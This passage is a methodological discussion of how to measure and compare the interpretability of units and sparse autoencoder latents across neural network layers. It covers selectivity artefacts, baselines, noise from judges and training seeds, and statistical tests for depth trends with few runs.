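Gale and colleagues show with invented data that a unit can have the maximum class selectivity of 1 if it responds to only one image from a large class, because its mean activation is tiny but positive for that class and zero for everything else. A unit that responds strongly to every image in the class and to no others gets the same score. The version of the formula in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds a very small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a completely silent unit scores 0 and one active image can move it from the bottom of the scale to the top.

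The effect doesn't require such an extreme case. Consider a test set with 1,000 classes of 50 images each, and a unit that responds with equal strength to randomly chosen images, so that it has no class preference at all. Its typical index depends on how often it fires:

| Images that activate the unit | Share of the test set | Typical class selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 2% | about 0.7 |
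| 25,000 | 50% | about 0.2 |

For example, if a unit is active on 1,000 images spread by chance over 1,000 classes, the average class has one active image, but the class with the most typically has five or six. With a maximum of five and an average of one, class selectivity is (5 − 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.67. If late units fire more rarely than early ones, class selectivity will rise with depth even if the units separate classes equally well.

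Real units show signs of this. In AlexNet, Gale and colleagues found a mean selectivity of 0.49 in conv5, the last convolutional layer, and 0.84 in fc6, the fully connected layer after it. But the means for each unit's second-best class were almost as high, at 0.46 and 0.82. If the fc6 units had been specific to one class, their mean for the second-best class should have been much lower. For the fc6 unit with the highest index, 0.93, no two of the 100 images that activated it most strongly came from the same class.

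The same paper also reports a test in which people looked at synthetic images optimised to activate a unit and said whether they could see a common object, animal or place. They said yes 21.7% of the time for conv5 and 21.0% for fc6. People therefore recognised something about equally often in both layers, despite the large rise in class selectivity between them. The test covers only concrete objects and places, so it would miss units with clear textures or colours.

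Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with an extra loss term that rewarded high class selectivity, which could have made units inactive on most images. In the ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 they checked, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs, even when the reward was strong enough to reduce accuracy. Rare activation is therefore unlikely to explain high selectivity in those networks, but it remains a concern for SAE latents and fully connected layers.

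A simple check is to shuffle the class labels of the images, recompute the index and repeat this many times. Shuffling removes any real link between the unit and the classes but keeps the number of active images the same. The part of the original score that remains after shuffling comes from rare firing and chance.

### Whether rare firing makes features clearer

As noted earlier, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no meaningful link between sparsity and the HIS, whether they counted silent positions or silent images. A link would be plausible, because a unit that fires rarely may respond to one specific thing. If rarely active units were easier to understand, the errors above would matter less, since the high scores would at least go to more interpretable units.

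This is good evidence against a strong link among ordinary units, but weaker evidence about SAE latents, which can be inactive far more often than the units in the study. The MIS results for SAEs suggest that sparsity helps up to a point. In the ResNet-50 layer described earlier, the average MIS levelled off once the number of active latents had fallen to about 100. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that the SAEs for the GoogLeNet layer were sparser than the original layer but had a similar MIS.

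Sparsity measured by image can change with depth simply because later maps are smaller. Suppose a unit in an early layer and a unit in a late layer each fire at 1% of positions, and that positions are independent. The early map of a ResNet-50 has 3,136 positions, so practically every image activates the early unit somewhere. The late map has 49, so the late unit doesn't fire at all in 0.99⁴⁹, or 61%, of images. The two units are equally sparse by position, but the late unit is much sparser by image. Neighbouring positions in real images are not independent, which makes the difference smaller but doesn't reverse it.

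Late features may also respond to rarer things, since more photographs contain edges than dog heads. The combined effect depends on the network, its training data and where in each block the researcher records activations, so it is better to measure sparsity in every layer than to assume that it rises with depth. A study should report the share of silent positions, which affects IoU masks, and the share of silent images, which affects the two-choice task and class selectivity.

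In the extreme case, a unit's activation never changes. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel call a unit constant if its highest and lowest activations over ImageNet's training set differ by less than 10⁻⁸. Of the 835 models, 256 had no constant units. More than 1% of units were constant in 89 models, and more than 5% in 22. The researchers excluded constant units because they have no behaviour to understand.

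Leaving out constant units is reasonable, but it can favour a layer with many of them. If 20% of a layer's units are constant and the rest have an average MIS of 0.90, the layer scores 0.90 without the constant units. Counting them as 0.5 lowers the score to 0.82, which is the average over all the layer's units. Even if few units in the whole network are constant, they may all be in a few layers. The cut-off of 10⁻⁸ is also not scaled to each layer's activations, so a layer with very small activations could have more units counted as constant than one with large activations. Dividing each layer's activations by their average size before applying the cut-off would avoid this.

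### Untrained networks

A score means little unless it is compared with the score that the same procedure gives an untrained network. For the MIS, the 50% expected from guessing is too low a baseline, because an untrained ResNet-50, which has colour-dependent units, already scores higher.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained one ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and computed the MIS after each. The average MIS jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training. During the first epoch, the late layers gained the most and the early layers did not improve.

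The gain from training can therefore vary with depth very differently from the raw score. Suppose an early layer scores 0.85 both before and after training, while a late layer rises from 0.60 to 0.85. Their raw scores after training are equal, but training added 0.25 to the late layer's score and nothing to the early layer's.

The early layer could still have learned something, because training could have replaced random colour filters with useful edge detectors that happen to get the same MIS. The MIS would give no evidence of that learning, so a researcher would need another measure to find it. The published result also comes from one training run, and the average fell after the first epoch, so the gain at the end of training may be different. Anyone comparing layers can measure that gain by scoring the final network and an untrained copy with the same images.

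The raw score measures how easily people can follow a layer's units, whatever the reason. To show that training makes late layers more interpretable, a researcher needs the gain.

### Rotated layers and random autoencoders

An untrained network lacks everything the trained one has learned. A random rotation of a trained layer is a narrower baseline, because it changes only which directions count as units. Zhou and colleagues found that rotating AlexNet's conv5 reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. The remaining 20% is an estimate of how many concepts arbitrary directions in that layer would match.

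They also tried partial rotations and found that the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew, which makes it less likely that the result came from one unlucky rotation. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. Both lost detectors. The Places365 network lost more, which the researchers attribute to its having started with more interpretable units. Layers also start with different counts, so a comparison across depth should report the counts before and after rotation, not only the loss.

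Rotation may lower some scores more than others. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction whose top images look like a consistent set of heads, although its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best original unit. A score based only on the top images, such as the HIS or the MIS, might therefore fall less than a count of detectors. Rotation also turns mostly inactive units into mixtures that are rarely exactly zero and can be negative. The class selectivity index therefore can't be used on the rotated layer, which differs from the original in sparsity as well as direction.

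For SAEs, a suitable baseline is an autoencoder with random weights that fires as rarely as the trained one. In a 2026 audit of SAEs on a language model, a random SAE matched for sparsity scored 0.694 on automated interpretability, which is 88% of the trained SAE's 0.790, without learning any features. Only the difference of 0.096 can be attributed to training, and only if it is larger than the reseed noise.

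The figures are for text, and the gap could be larger or smaller in an image network, but the reason for the test applies to both. A random latent is still a direction in a trained network's activations, so its strongest examples may share something a judge can describe. If late layers already group images by subject, random latents there may also get high scores. SAE scores could then rise with depth because of the layers' activations, even if the SAE adds no more in late layers than in early ones.

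### Reporting a baseline for every layer

Since baselines can vary with depth, each layer needs its own. Subtracting one network-wide value from every layer leaves their order and the gaps between them unchanged, so it can't correct a trend. The choice of baseline depends on the claim:

| Baseline | What it keeps | If it scores as high as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer in an untrained network | Design, width and receptive field | The score gives no evidence of learning |
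| Random rotation of the trained layer | The layer's information and width | The units are no clearer than arbitrary directions |
| Random SAE with matched sparsity | The layer's activations, the dictionary size and how often latents fire | Training the SAE has not made its latents clearer |
| Shuffled class labels | Each unit's activations | The class selectivity comes from rare firing or chance |

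The baseline has to go through the same steps as the original, with the same images, thresholds, judge and rules for silent units. It also needs several random draws, because a single random network or rotation may be unusual.

Researchers can express the result as a gain, which is the score minus the baseline, or as a share of the possible gain, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). These two measures can rank layers differently. If an early layer scores 0.95 with a baseline of 0.85, and a late layer scores 0.80 with a baseline of 0.65, the late layer has the larger gain, 0.15 against 0.10, but the early layer has the larger share of its possible gain, 67% against 43%. Neither measure suits every purpose, so the table should list each layer's raw score and baseline side by side so that readers can compute both.

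## Measuring the noise: images, judges, units and training runs

A gap between two layers can hold at every threshold, remain after the researcher subtracts a baseline, and still be an accident of the images, units or random seeds in the study. To find out, the researcher has to repeat the measurement and change one of these at a time. From the smallest scale to the largest, the sources of chance variation are:

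| What varies by chance | How to measure the variation |
|---|---|
| Tasks and images for each unit | Score the same units with new tasks, or on a separate set of images |
| Human raters or automated judges | Ask other people, or run the judge again with a new seed |
| Units sampled from the layer | Draw another sample from the same layer |
| Seed of the SAE | Train another SAE on the same network |
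| Seed of the network | Train the network again from new random weights |

### The error in a gap between two layers

Suppose a researcher trains a network S times. In each run the researcher scores m units in each of two layers, with n tasks per unit, and then averages the gap between the layers over all runs. The variance of this average gap is

2 · [ v_run / S + v_unit / (S·m) + v_task / (S·m·n) ]

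Here v_task is the variance between tasks for the same unit, and v_unit is the variance between the true scores of units in the same layer. The remaining term, v_run, is half the variance across training runs of the true gap between the layers, because the formula doubles everything in the brackets. A run that makes both layers clearer by the same amount doesn't change the gap, so it adds nothing to v_run.

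As an example, take spreads (standard deviations) of 0.02 between runs, 0.13 between units and 0.4 between tasks. The value for tasks is the spread of a single right-or-wrong answer when people are right 80% of the time, and the value for units is close to what human data suggest. The value for runs is an assumption, since published layer comparisons give no estimate of it. With one run, 500 units per layer and 20 tasks per unit, the variance is

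2 · [0.0004 + 0.000034 + 0.000016] = 0.0009

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 0.030. If the researcher ignores variation between runs, they get only 0.010. A gap of 0.03 then looks like three standard errors, which most readers would accept as solid evidence, but it is only one standard error for conclusions about the training recipe.

Scoring more units can't repair this, because m doesn't appear in the first term:

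| Training runs | Units per layer in each run | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.029 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.028 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.013 |

Scoring 100 units from each of five training runs takes no more scoring than 500 units from one run, yet it nearly halves the error. It does require training four more networks.

For a claim about one trained network, it is correct to leave out v_run, and the error can be even smaller than 0.010. The formula assumes a layer has infinitely many units, so the unit term should be multiplied by (1 − m/N) to account for the layer's actual number of units, N. If the layers have 512 units and the researcher scores 500 of them, the standard error for that network falls to about 0.006, while the standard error for a claim about the recipe stays at 0.029.

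### Units and raters in human studies

If 30 people judge a unit and the true success rate is 80%, the standard error of the unit's score is √(0.8 · 0.2 / 30) = 0.073. This noise limits how closely any automated score can match the human scores.

The calculation assumes that the 30 answers are independent. In the 2023 human study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected three answers to each task, so 30 answers covered ten tasks. People who see the same images tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between answers to the same task were 0.2, the standard error would rise from 0.073 to 0.086.

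Differences between units matter more. In a pilot with GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, the researchers found that unit scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. If that figure includes answer noise of 0.073, the standard deviation of the units' true scores is √(0.15² − 0.073²), or about 0.13.

From the total spread, a researcher can work out how many units a comparison needs. The power of a study is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of units per layer is

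2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.15² / d²

where d is the gap. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Finding a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 141 units per layer, and a gap of 10 points about 35. A gap of 2 points would take about 880, more than most convolutional layers have.

The early 3 × 3 convolutions of a ResNet-50 have only 64 units each, so 141 units can't be sampled from one layer, but scoring all 64 removes the sampling error for that network. Only the answer noise remains, and the standard error of a gap between two such layers is 0.073 · √(2/64), or 0.013. A 5-point gap would then be almost four standard errors, although it would still come from one training run.

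It is usually better to spend a fixed budget on more units than on more answers per unit. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 141 units per layer with 30 answers each, and about 106 even with unlimited answers. With ten answers each, it would take about 207 units, but the total number of answers per layer would drop from 4,230 to 2,070. The 2023 study paid workers 2.79 US dollars for a session with 40 real trials. At that rate, the cost per layer would fall from about 295 dollars to 144, before fees and rejected sessions.

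Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose their sample size to detect a 10-point difference between two networks with 95% power at a 1% significance level. They calculated that this took 86 units per network, but used 84 because 84 units with 30 answers each divide evenly among 63 participants. The sample suits that purpose, but it leaves few units for any one layer. GoogLeNet has nine Inception blocks, so an even split gives about nine units per block. A comparison of two blocks would then have 80% power only if the gap were at least about 19 points. A test that uses all layers at once can detect smaller trends, but the study provides little evidence about any particular pair of layers.

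The figure of 0.15 may also underestimate the spread in other studies. The pilot's participants were the first authors and other members of their laboratory, who understood the task and had reason to concentrate. Attention varies more among crowd workers. Of the 133,310 trials the researchers collected outside their pilots, only 76,000 passed every quality check. The checks excluded people who rushed the instructions, missed the obvious trials or nearly always picked the image in the same position.

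Differences between people distort a comparison of two layers less when the same people judge both, because a careless participant then lowers both scores. If one group judges the early layers and another judges the late ones, any difference between the groups becomes part of the measured gap between the layers. The researcher should also choose the quality checks before seeing the scores and apply the same ones to every layer.

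### Tasks and images in the Machine Interpretability Score

The MIS needs no human answers, but it still depends on which images each task uses. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tested this in GoogLeNet by computing each unit's MIS with 1 to 19 tasks and comparing it with the score from 20. The average absolute difference was below 0.1 even with a single task, and it shrank towards zero as they added tasks.

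They did this in two ways. When they kept the earlier tasks and added new ones, the score settled quickly, which was partly inevitable because the 20-task score includes all the tasks in the 19-task score. In normal use, changing the number of tasks also changes which images go into all the others. When they recreated every task each time, the score settled more slowly. Neither version measures how much two 20-task scores for the same unit would differ, which is the noise in a published table.

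If a unit's MIS from one task differs from its MIS from 20 tasks by 0.08 on average, the spread between tasks would be roughly 0.10. This is much less than the spread of 0.4 for human answers, because the MIS averages probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. With 20 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.02 for one unit and 0.001 for an average over 500 units. Task noise is therefore unlikely to explain a gap between the average MIS of two large layers.

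The set of images as a whole can matter more. All 20 tasks and all the units draw on the same collection. If it has few pictures of boats, every boat detector gets poor reference images, and scoring more boat detectors doesn't help. One check is to split the images into two random halves, compute every layer's score on each half and compare the gaps between layers. Each half of ImageNet's training set would have about 640,000 images. The 200 strongest images would be twice as large a share of a half as of the full set, which makes the tasks slightly harder, so the researcher should compare the halves with each other and not with the full set.

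### Running an automated judge again

Scores based on written descriptions are also noisy because the language models that write and test the descriptions can answer differently each time. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this reseed noise for SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs on language models, by running every test five times on the same SAE with different seeds. The main SAE had about 65,000 latents and came from layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2b.

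Each run of SAEBench's automated interpretability evaluation drew 1,000 latents at random. The score averaged 0.839 over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004. From this, Chanin calculated that a gap between two SAEs, each evaluated once, must be at least 0.016 to be reliable.

The calculation has three steps:

1. If a single score has variance σ², the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2.
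2. The true σ is unknown, and five runs give only an estimate, s. The usual multiplier for 95% confidence, 1.96, therefore has to be replaced by the value from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, 2.776.
3. The smallest reliable gap is 2.776 · √2 · s, or 3.93 times the spread. With s = 0.004, this is 0.016.

Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. For R evaluations of each, Chanin gives the formula t · s · √(2/R), where t has 2R − 2 degrees of freedom. The paper then states that the threshold is roughly 1.6 times the spread for three evaluations and 1.0 times for five, but the formula gives larger values:

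| Evaluations of each SAE | Multiplier from the formula | Multiplier in the paper | Smallest reliable gap if s = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 1.6 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 1.0 | 0.006 |

The paper's values for three and five evaluations match the formula without the factor √2. Someone who used them would accept a gap of 0.007 after three evaluations, although the correct threshold is 0.009. The formula assumes that the researcher estimates the spread, s, from the new evaluations. If s comes from five earlier runs, t stays at 2.776 and the multiplier for five evaluations is 1.76.

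To separate the judge's noise from the effect of sampling latents, Chanin repeated the test with the same 1,000 latents every time. The spread fell from 0.004 to 0.002, so in this SAE much of the noise came from the choice of latents. In three other SAEs the spread fell by at most 0.001, which suggests that the judge contributed more. These estimates are rough because each comes from five runs.

Using the same latents every time makes a score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. In one of the other SAEs, the fixed latents scored 0.829 on average and the random ones 0.820. That difference is three times the reseed spread of 0.003. Repeating the test on the fixed latents would not show it. A layer comparison that scores one fixed sample of units per layer has the same problem, so its error bars should include the variation between units.

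The audit also shows that the gain from training in the previous section's random-SAE baseline, 0.096 in the automated score, is far above the threshold for evaluation noise. Chanin evaluated both SAEs three times in that test, and their spreads were 0.012 and 0.010, which puts the threshold for three evaluations at about 0.025. The spreads were larger than in the main test partly because each evaluation used only 200 latents.

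All these figures come from language models, and there is no reason to expect 0.016 to apply to an image network. Judging images involves different evidence, and the spread may depend on the layer if, for example, textures are harder to describe consistently than animals. Among the four language-model SAEs, the spread for automated interpretability stayed between 0.003 and 0.004, but for one of the other tests it ranged from 0.007 to 0.060. Across tests on the main SAE, the spread ranged from about 0.1% to 39% of the average score. A researcher should therefore run the judge about five times on at least one early, one middle and one late layer. This need not be expensive, since the judge in Chanin's reseeding study cost about 30 US dollars for all four SAEs.

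A score can vary little between seeds and still be invalid. Chanin shuffled a sparse autoencoder's decoder so that its latents no longer matched their directions in the network. The automated score stayed at 0.790 because the test depends only on when latents fire. A judge can likewise give the same biased answer every time, so the researcher has to change the judge as well as the seed to detect the bias.

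### Training the network again

There is little evidence on how network seeds affect interpretability scores. Some of the most direct comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose three retrained AlexNets had nearly the same accuracy (about 50%) and similar numbers of detectors.

In the same experiment, training without dropout (randomly switching off units) produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization considerably reduced the number of detectors. The seed therefore seems to matter less than these training choices, at least for AlexNet.

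The comparison covered only the last convolutional layer, so it can't show how much the gap between two layers varies from run to run. If the last layer had 80 unique detectors in every run, but an earlier layer had 50 in one run and 70 in another, the gap would shift from 30 to 10. Measuring v_run therefore requires scoring both layers in each repeated run.

Three repeats also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the gap is normally distributed and three runs give a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5s to 6.3s. With five runs it narrows to 0.6s to 2.9s, and with ten to 0.7s to 1.8s. Three similar results are some evidence that the spread is small, but they don't rule out a spread several times as large as the one observed.

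### Training the SAE again

Seeds have a much more visible effect on individual SAE latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their initial random weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. A latent counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

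Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained from different seeds on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. The share of latents with a counterpart rose only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

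Paulo and Belrose scored descriptions of the latents for accuracy. Latents shared by more SAEs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE also had accurate descriptions. One SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another would learn.

The share of common latents was nearly constant across the middle layers of the language model but lower in the early layers and the last layer. It also fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once. If image networks behave similarly, one layer's SAE could be less reproducible than another's because of the layer's depth or the SAE's settings, so researchers should estimate seed noise separately for each layer.

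Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed this up with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in a chosen SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many latents had a match in nearly every SAE, a smaller group had one in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

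The 75% figure is compatible with the earlier 30% and 42% because Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEs with fewer latents, from a different model, and didn't require the encoder weights to match. Their stable latents also did better on automated interpretability, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores as the unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

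*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents from different seeds do the same thing in the network. The study used two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five SAEs in each of three settings. Li removed one latent's contribution at a layer, recorded how the model's output changed, and then did the same with the matching latent from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

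Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the other SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents. Two latents can point the same way and still fire on different parts of an image, so matching directions alone are not enough to show that two seeds produced the same feature. The percentages may not carry over to convolutional networks.

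### Why different latents can give a stable average

Two SAEs that share only 30% of their latents can still have similar average interpretability scores, because the average depends on how clear the latents are, not on which features they represent. For example, one SAE might have a latent for spaniels where the other has one for terriers. If people understand both equally well, this difference doesn't change the average.

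Large dictionaries also average out most of the remaining differences. Suppose two SAEs have 2,048 latents each, the scores have a spread of 0.13, and 70% of the latents differ between the SAEs. If both draw these latents from the same pool of possible features, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages is

0.7 · 0.13 · √(2 / 1,434) = 0.003

where 1,434 is the number of latents that differ. Replacing most of the dictionary would thus change the average by only a few thousandths.

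The results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a further reason. Their unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. For example, if a set of patterns varies along two dimensions, such as the brightness and colour of a background, one SAE might describe them with latents at 0 and 90 degrees and another with latents at 45 and 135 degrees. The nearest latents in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, but both SAEs describe the same patterns. Their scores could therefore be similar, although one set of directions could be easier to name.

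Li's vision SAEs show such stability in whole-SAE statistics. In layer 6 of DINOv2, the share of variance that the five SAEs left unexplained ranged only from 0.104 to 0.105, and the average number of active latents from 552 to 554. These statistics measure reconstruction and sparsity, so interpretability scores may not be equally stable.

Averaging over more latents can't remove a shift that affects a whole SAE. If one seed produces more latents that mix unrelated patterns, the layer's score falls no matter how many latents the researcher scores. Chanin's audit gives some idea of how large such shifts are. It includes four versions of an SAE that differed in a single setting, with three training seeds per version and scores from nine checkpoints per run.

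Differences between checkpoints of the same run accounted for 72% of the variance in the automated interpretability score, differences between the versions for 16%, and differences between seeds for 11%. Each seed's score was an average over nine checkpoints, so independent noise between checkpoints would by itself produce about 8 of the 11 percentage points attributed to seeds. There is therefore little evidence of a real seed effect on this score.

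Scores that depend on particular latents were less stable. One test in the audit picks the single latent that best identifies a category of text, such as a profession, and measures its accuracy. Seeds accounted for 71% of the variance in this test and the versions for 5%. That makes sense, because the result depends on whether a seed produces the right latent. A layer's number of unique detectors may be unstable for the same reason, since it depends on which concepts the latents cover as well as how clear the latents are.

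Rankings were often unstable too. Of the 34 scores in the audit, nine had a different best version for each of the three seeds, 16 had two different best versions, including automated interpretability, and nine had the same one every time. Chanin warns against reading too much into the nine scores with three winners. If the best of the four versions were random for each seed, a score would have three different winners with a probability of 4 · 3 · 2 / 4³, or 37.5%, which would give about 13 such scores. But only about two scores would have the same winner every time, so some of the nine consistent ones probably reflect real differences. The four versions were very similar, and two layers of a network may be easier to tell apart. Still, a gap above the reseed threshold shows only that the two trained SAEs being compared would probably keep their order in another evaluation, and newly trained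 ones might not.

A study that scores latents has to allow for both kinds of training seed. If a researcher trains S networks and Q SAEs per layer in each, the term v_run/S in the variance formula becomes

v_net / S + v_SAE / (S·Q)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 across network seeds and 0.01 across SAE seeds. Training five SAEs per layer on a single network gives a standard error of 0.029 for the gap between two layers, before adding the noise from latents and tasks. Training one SAE per layer on each of five networks takes the same number of SAEs and lowers the standard error to 0.014.

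## Testing for a trend, and reading a table with one to three runs

Suppose a researcher trains the same convolutional network from three random seeds and scores 500 units in an early, a middle and a late layer each time. The results below are invented.

| Run | Early | Middle | Late | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
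| Average | 0.813 | 0.830 | 0.843 | 0.030 |

If the researcher had stopped after run 1, they would have seen a clean rise of five points. The averages over all three runs also rise, but the early and late layers tie in run 2, and the middle layer scores highest in run 3.

### How often chance puts layers in order

Three layers can be ranked by interpretability in six orders. If the layers are equally interpretable and their noise is independent, each order is equally likely, so a third of runs will show a steady trend from early to late layers, half of them rising and half falling. Averaging several runs doesn't change this, because the three averages can also come in six equally likely orders. Publishing only the run with the clearest trend makes a false trend more likely to be reported, since the probability that at least one of three runs rises steadily is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%.

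Scores that consistently rise or fall from layer to layer are stronger evidence of a trend when there are more layers. With four layers, 2 of the 24 possible orders rise or fall throughout (8.3%), and with five layers, 2 of 120 do (1.7%). *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, uses such exact counts for small groups of models, because the usual approximate formulas overstate significance when there are few points.

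These counts assume that each layer's noise is independent of its neighbours', which is doubtful because each layer builds on the one before. If a run's scores instead drift up or down at random from one layer to the next, the scores across five layers will rise at every step or fall at every step one time in eight.

The same assumption affects how much evidence repeated runs provide. If three runs all rose through all three layers, or all fell, the probability under independent noise would be 2 · (1/6)³, or 0.9%. But a seed might tilt a network's whole profile up or down, in which case three runs would tilt the same way by chance 25% of the time. It is therefore safer to reduce each run to one number, such as the late-minus-early gap, and compare that number across runs.

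The simplest comparison is a sign test, which counts only the direction of the gap between layers in each run. If the layers are equal, all n gaps have the same direction with probability 2 · (1/2)ⁿ, which is 25% for three runs, 6.3% for five and 3.1% for six. A two-sided sign test therefore needs at least six runs to reach the 5% level. In the invented table, run 2 favors neither layer, so the test excludes it. The other two runs agree, which would happen half the time if the layers were equal.

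### What three runs can show

A paired t-test also uses the size of the gaps. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends pairing where the design allows it, because pairing removes whatever affects both sides of a comparison equally. Here it removes any change that makes all layers of a run clearer. The test statistic is the mean gap divided by its standard error:

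t = d̄ / (s / √S)

where d̄ is the mean gap, s is the standard deviation of the gaps between runs and S is the number of runs. The gaps of 0.05, 0.00 and 0.04 have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.026, so the standard error is 0.015 and t is 1.96.

With many runs, a t-statistic of 1.96 would be just enough for significance at the 5% level. With three runs there are only two degrees of freedom, so the threshold is 4.30. The p-value, the probability of a mean gap at least this extreme if the true gap were zero, is about 0.19. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −0.04 to 0.10.

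The late layer could therefore be ten points clearer than the early one or four points less clear, so we can't tell from the table whether there is a trend. Even if the true gap were 0.03 and the true spread 0.026, a study with three runs would find a significant difference only about 21% of the time.

The size of gap that a study can detect depends heavily on the number of runs:

| Runs | Mean gap must exceed its spread by a factor of | Smallest significant gap if the spread is 0.026 |
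|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.019 |

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of agents with and without memory in a simulated grid world. A pilot with three seeds could have detected only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more. Detecting a 5-point gap would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run. Three evaluations per run would only reduce that to 36 seeds, because most of the variation comes from real differences between the trained agents.

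The invented table can help to plan a larger study only roughly, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If the spread really is 0.026, detecting a gap of 0.03 with 80% power takes about nine runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, tested pilots of five runs per method and found that two-thirds of them led to studies that were too small. Replacing the estimated variance with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval brought the studies much closer to the intended power. For three runs, that rule multiplies the spread by 2.1, and the invented study would need about 30 runs instead of nine.

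The t-test also assumes that the gaps are roughly normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check this. Knopov and Shvai examined a public collection of 1,000 copies of one small convolutional network, each trained from a different seed. The average accuracy was 49% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but a minority of seeds did much worse, and the worst was 8 points below the median. If interpretability scores have a similar tail, a three-run study would probably miss it, because 86% of such studies will include none of the worst 5% of seeds.

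### Using the scores of individual units

Keeping a score for every unit makes more detailed analyses possible, but they can't replace missing runs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that the classical tests for comparing learning algorithms assume many datasets or many splits of the data, whereas deep learning experiments often use one dataset and a few seeds.

The analysis should start from a contrast fixed before anyone sees the scores. A contrast is a weighted sum of the layer scores whose weights add up to zero. With three layers, late minus early has weights of −1, 0 and 1. For five evenly spaced layers, weights of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 measure the slope of a straight line. With three evenly spaced layers, the middle score has no effect on the slope.

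The simplest approach is then to compute the contrast in each independent run and apply the t-test to these few numbers. Krishnamachari recommends this method, with one summary number per run, as the safe default.

A bootstrap keeps the individual units in the analysis. It estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw three runs from the three available, with replacement, so that some runs may appear twice and others not at all.
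2. Within each drawn run, draw units with replacement from each layer.
3. Compute the average gap, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The first step matters most. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which trains models on long records of people and households, compares two ways of computing an interval for an effect of 0.0037 measured with five seeds. Averaging over seeds and resampling only the households gave 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well gave −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports the effect as a null result.

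With three runs, even the correct bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. For the invented table, resampling the runs alone gives a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.05, which are the smallest and largest gaps. The interval reaches both because the bootstrap draws any given run all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. If gaps vary symmetrically around the true value, the range of three gaps contains it only 75% of the time. Resampling the units as well widens the interval slightly.

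*GraSP* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses this kind of bootstrap with three runs. Its intervals could have the same weakness if the runs differ a lot. Knopov and Shvai recommend a t-based interval for two or three runs, and Krishnamachari prefers one for fewer than about eight.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that resampling both groups and their contents is more conservative than resampling whole groups and leaving their contents alone. In a comparison of layers, the groups are runs and the contents are units. The differences between runs already include the noise from sampling units, so resampling the units counts that noise again. The effect is small with 500 units per layer but could be large with nine.

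A mixed model is another option. It estimates the layer averages and the different sources of variation together:

score = layer average + run effect + run-by-layer effect + unit effect

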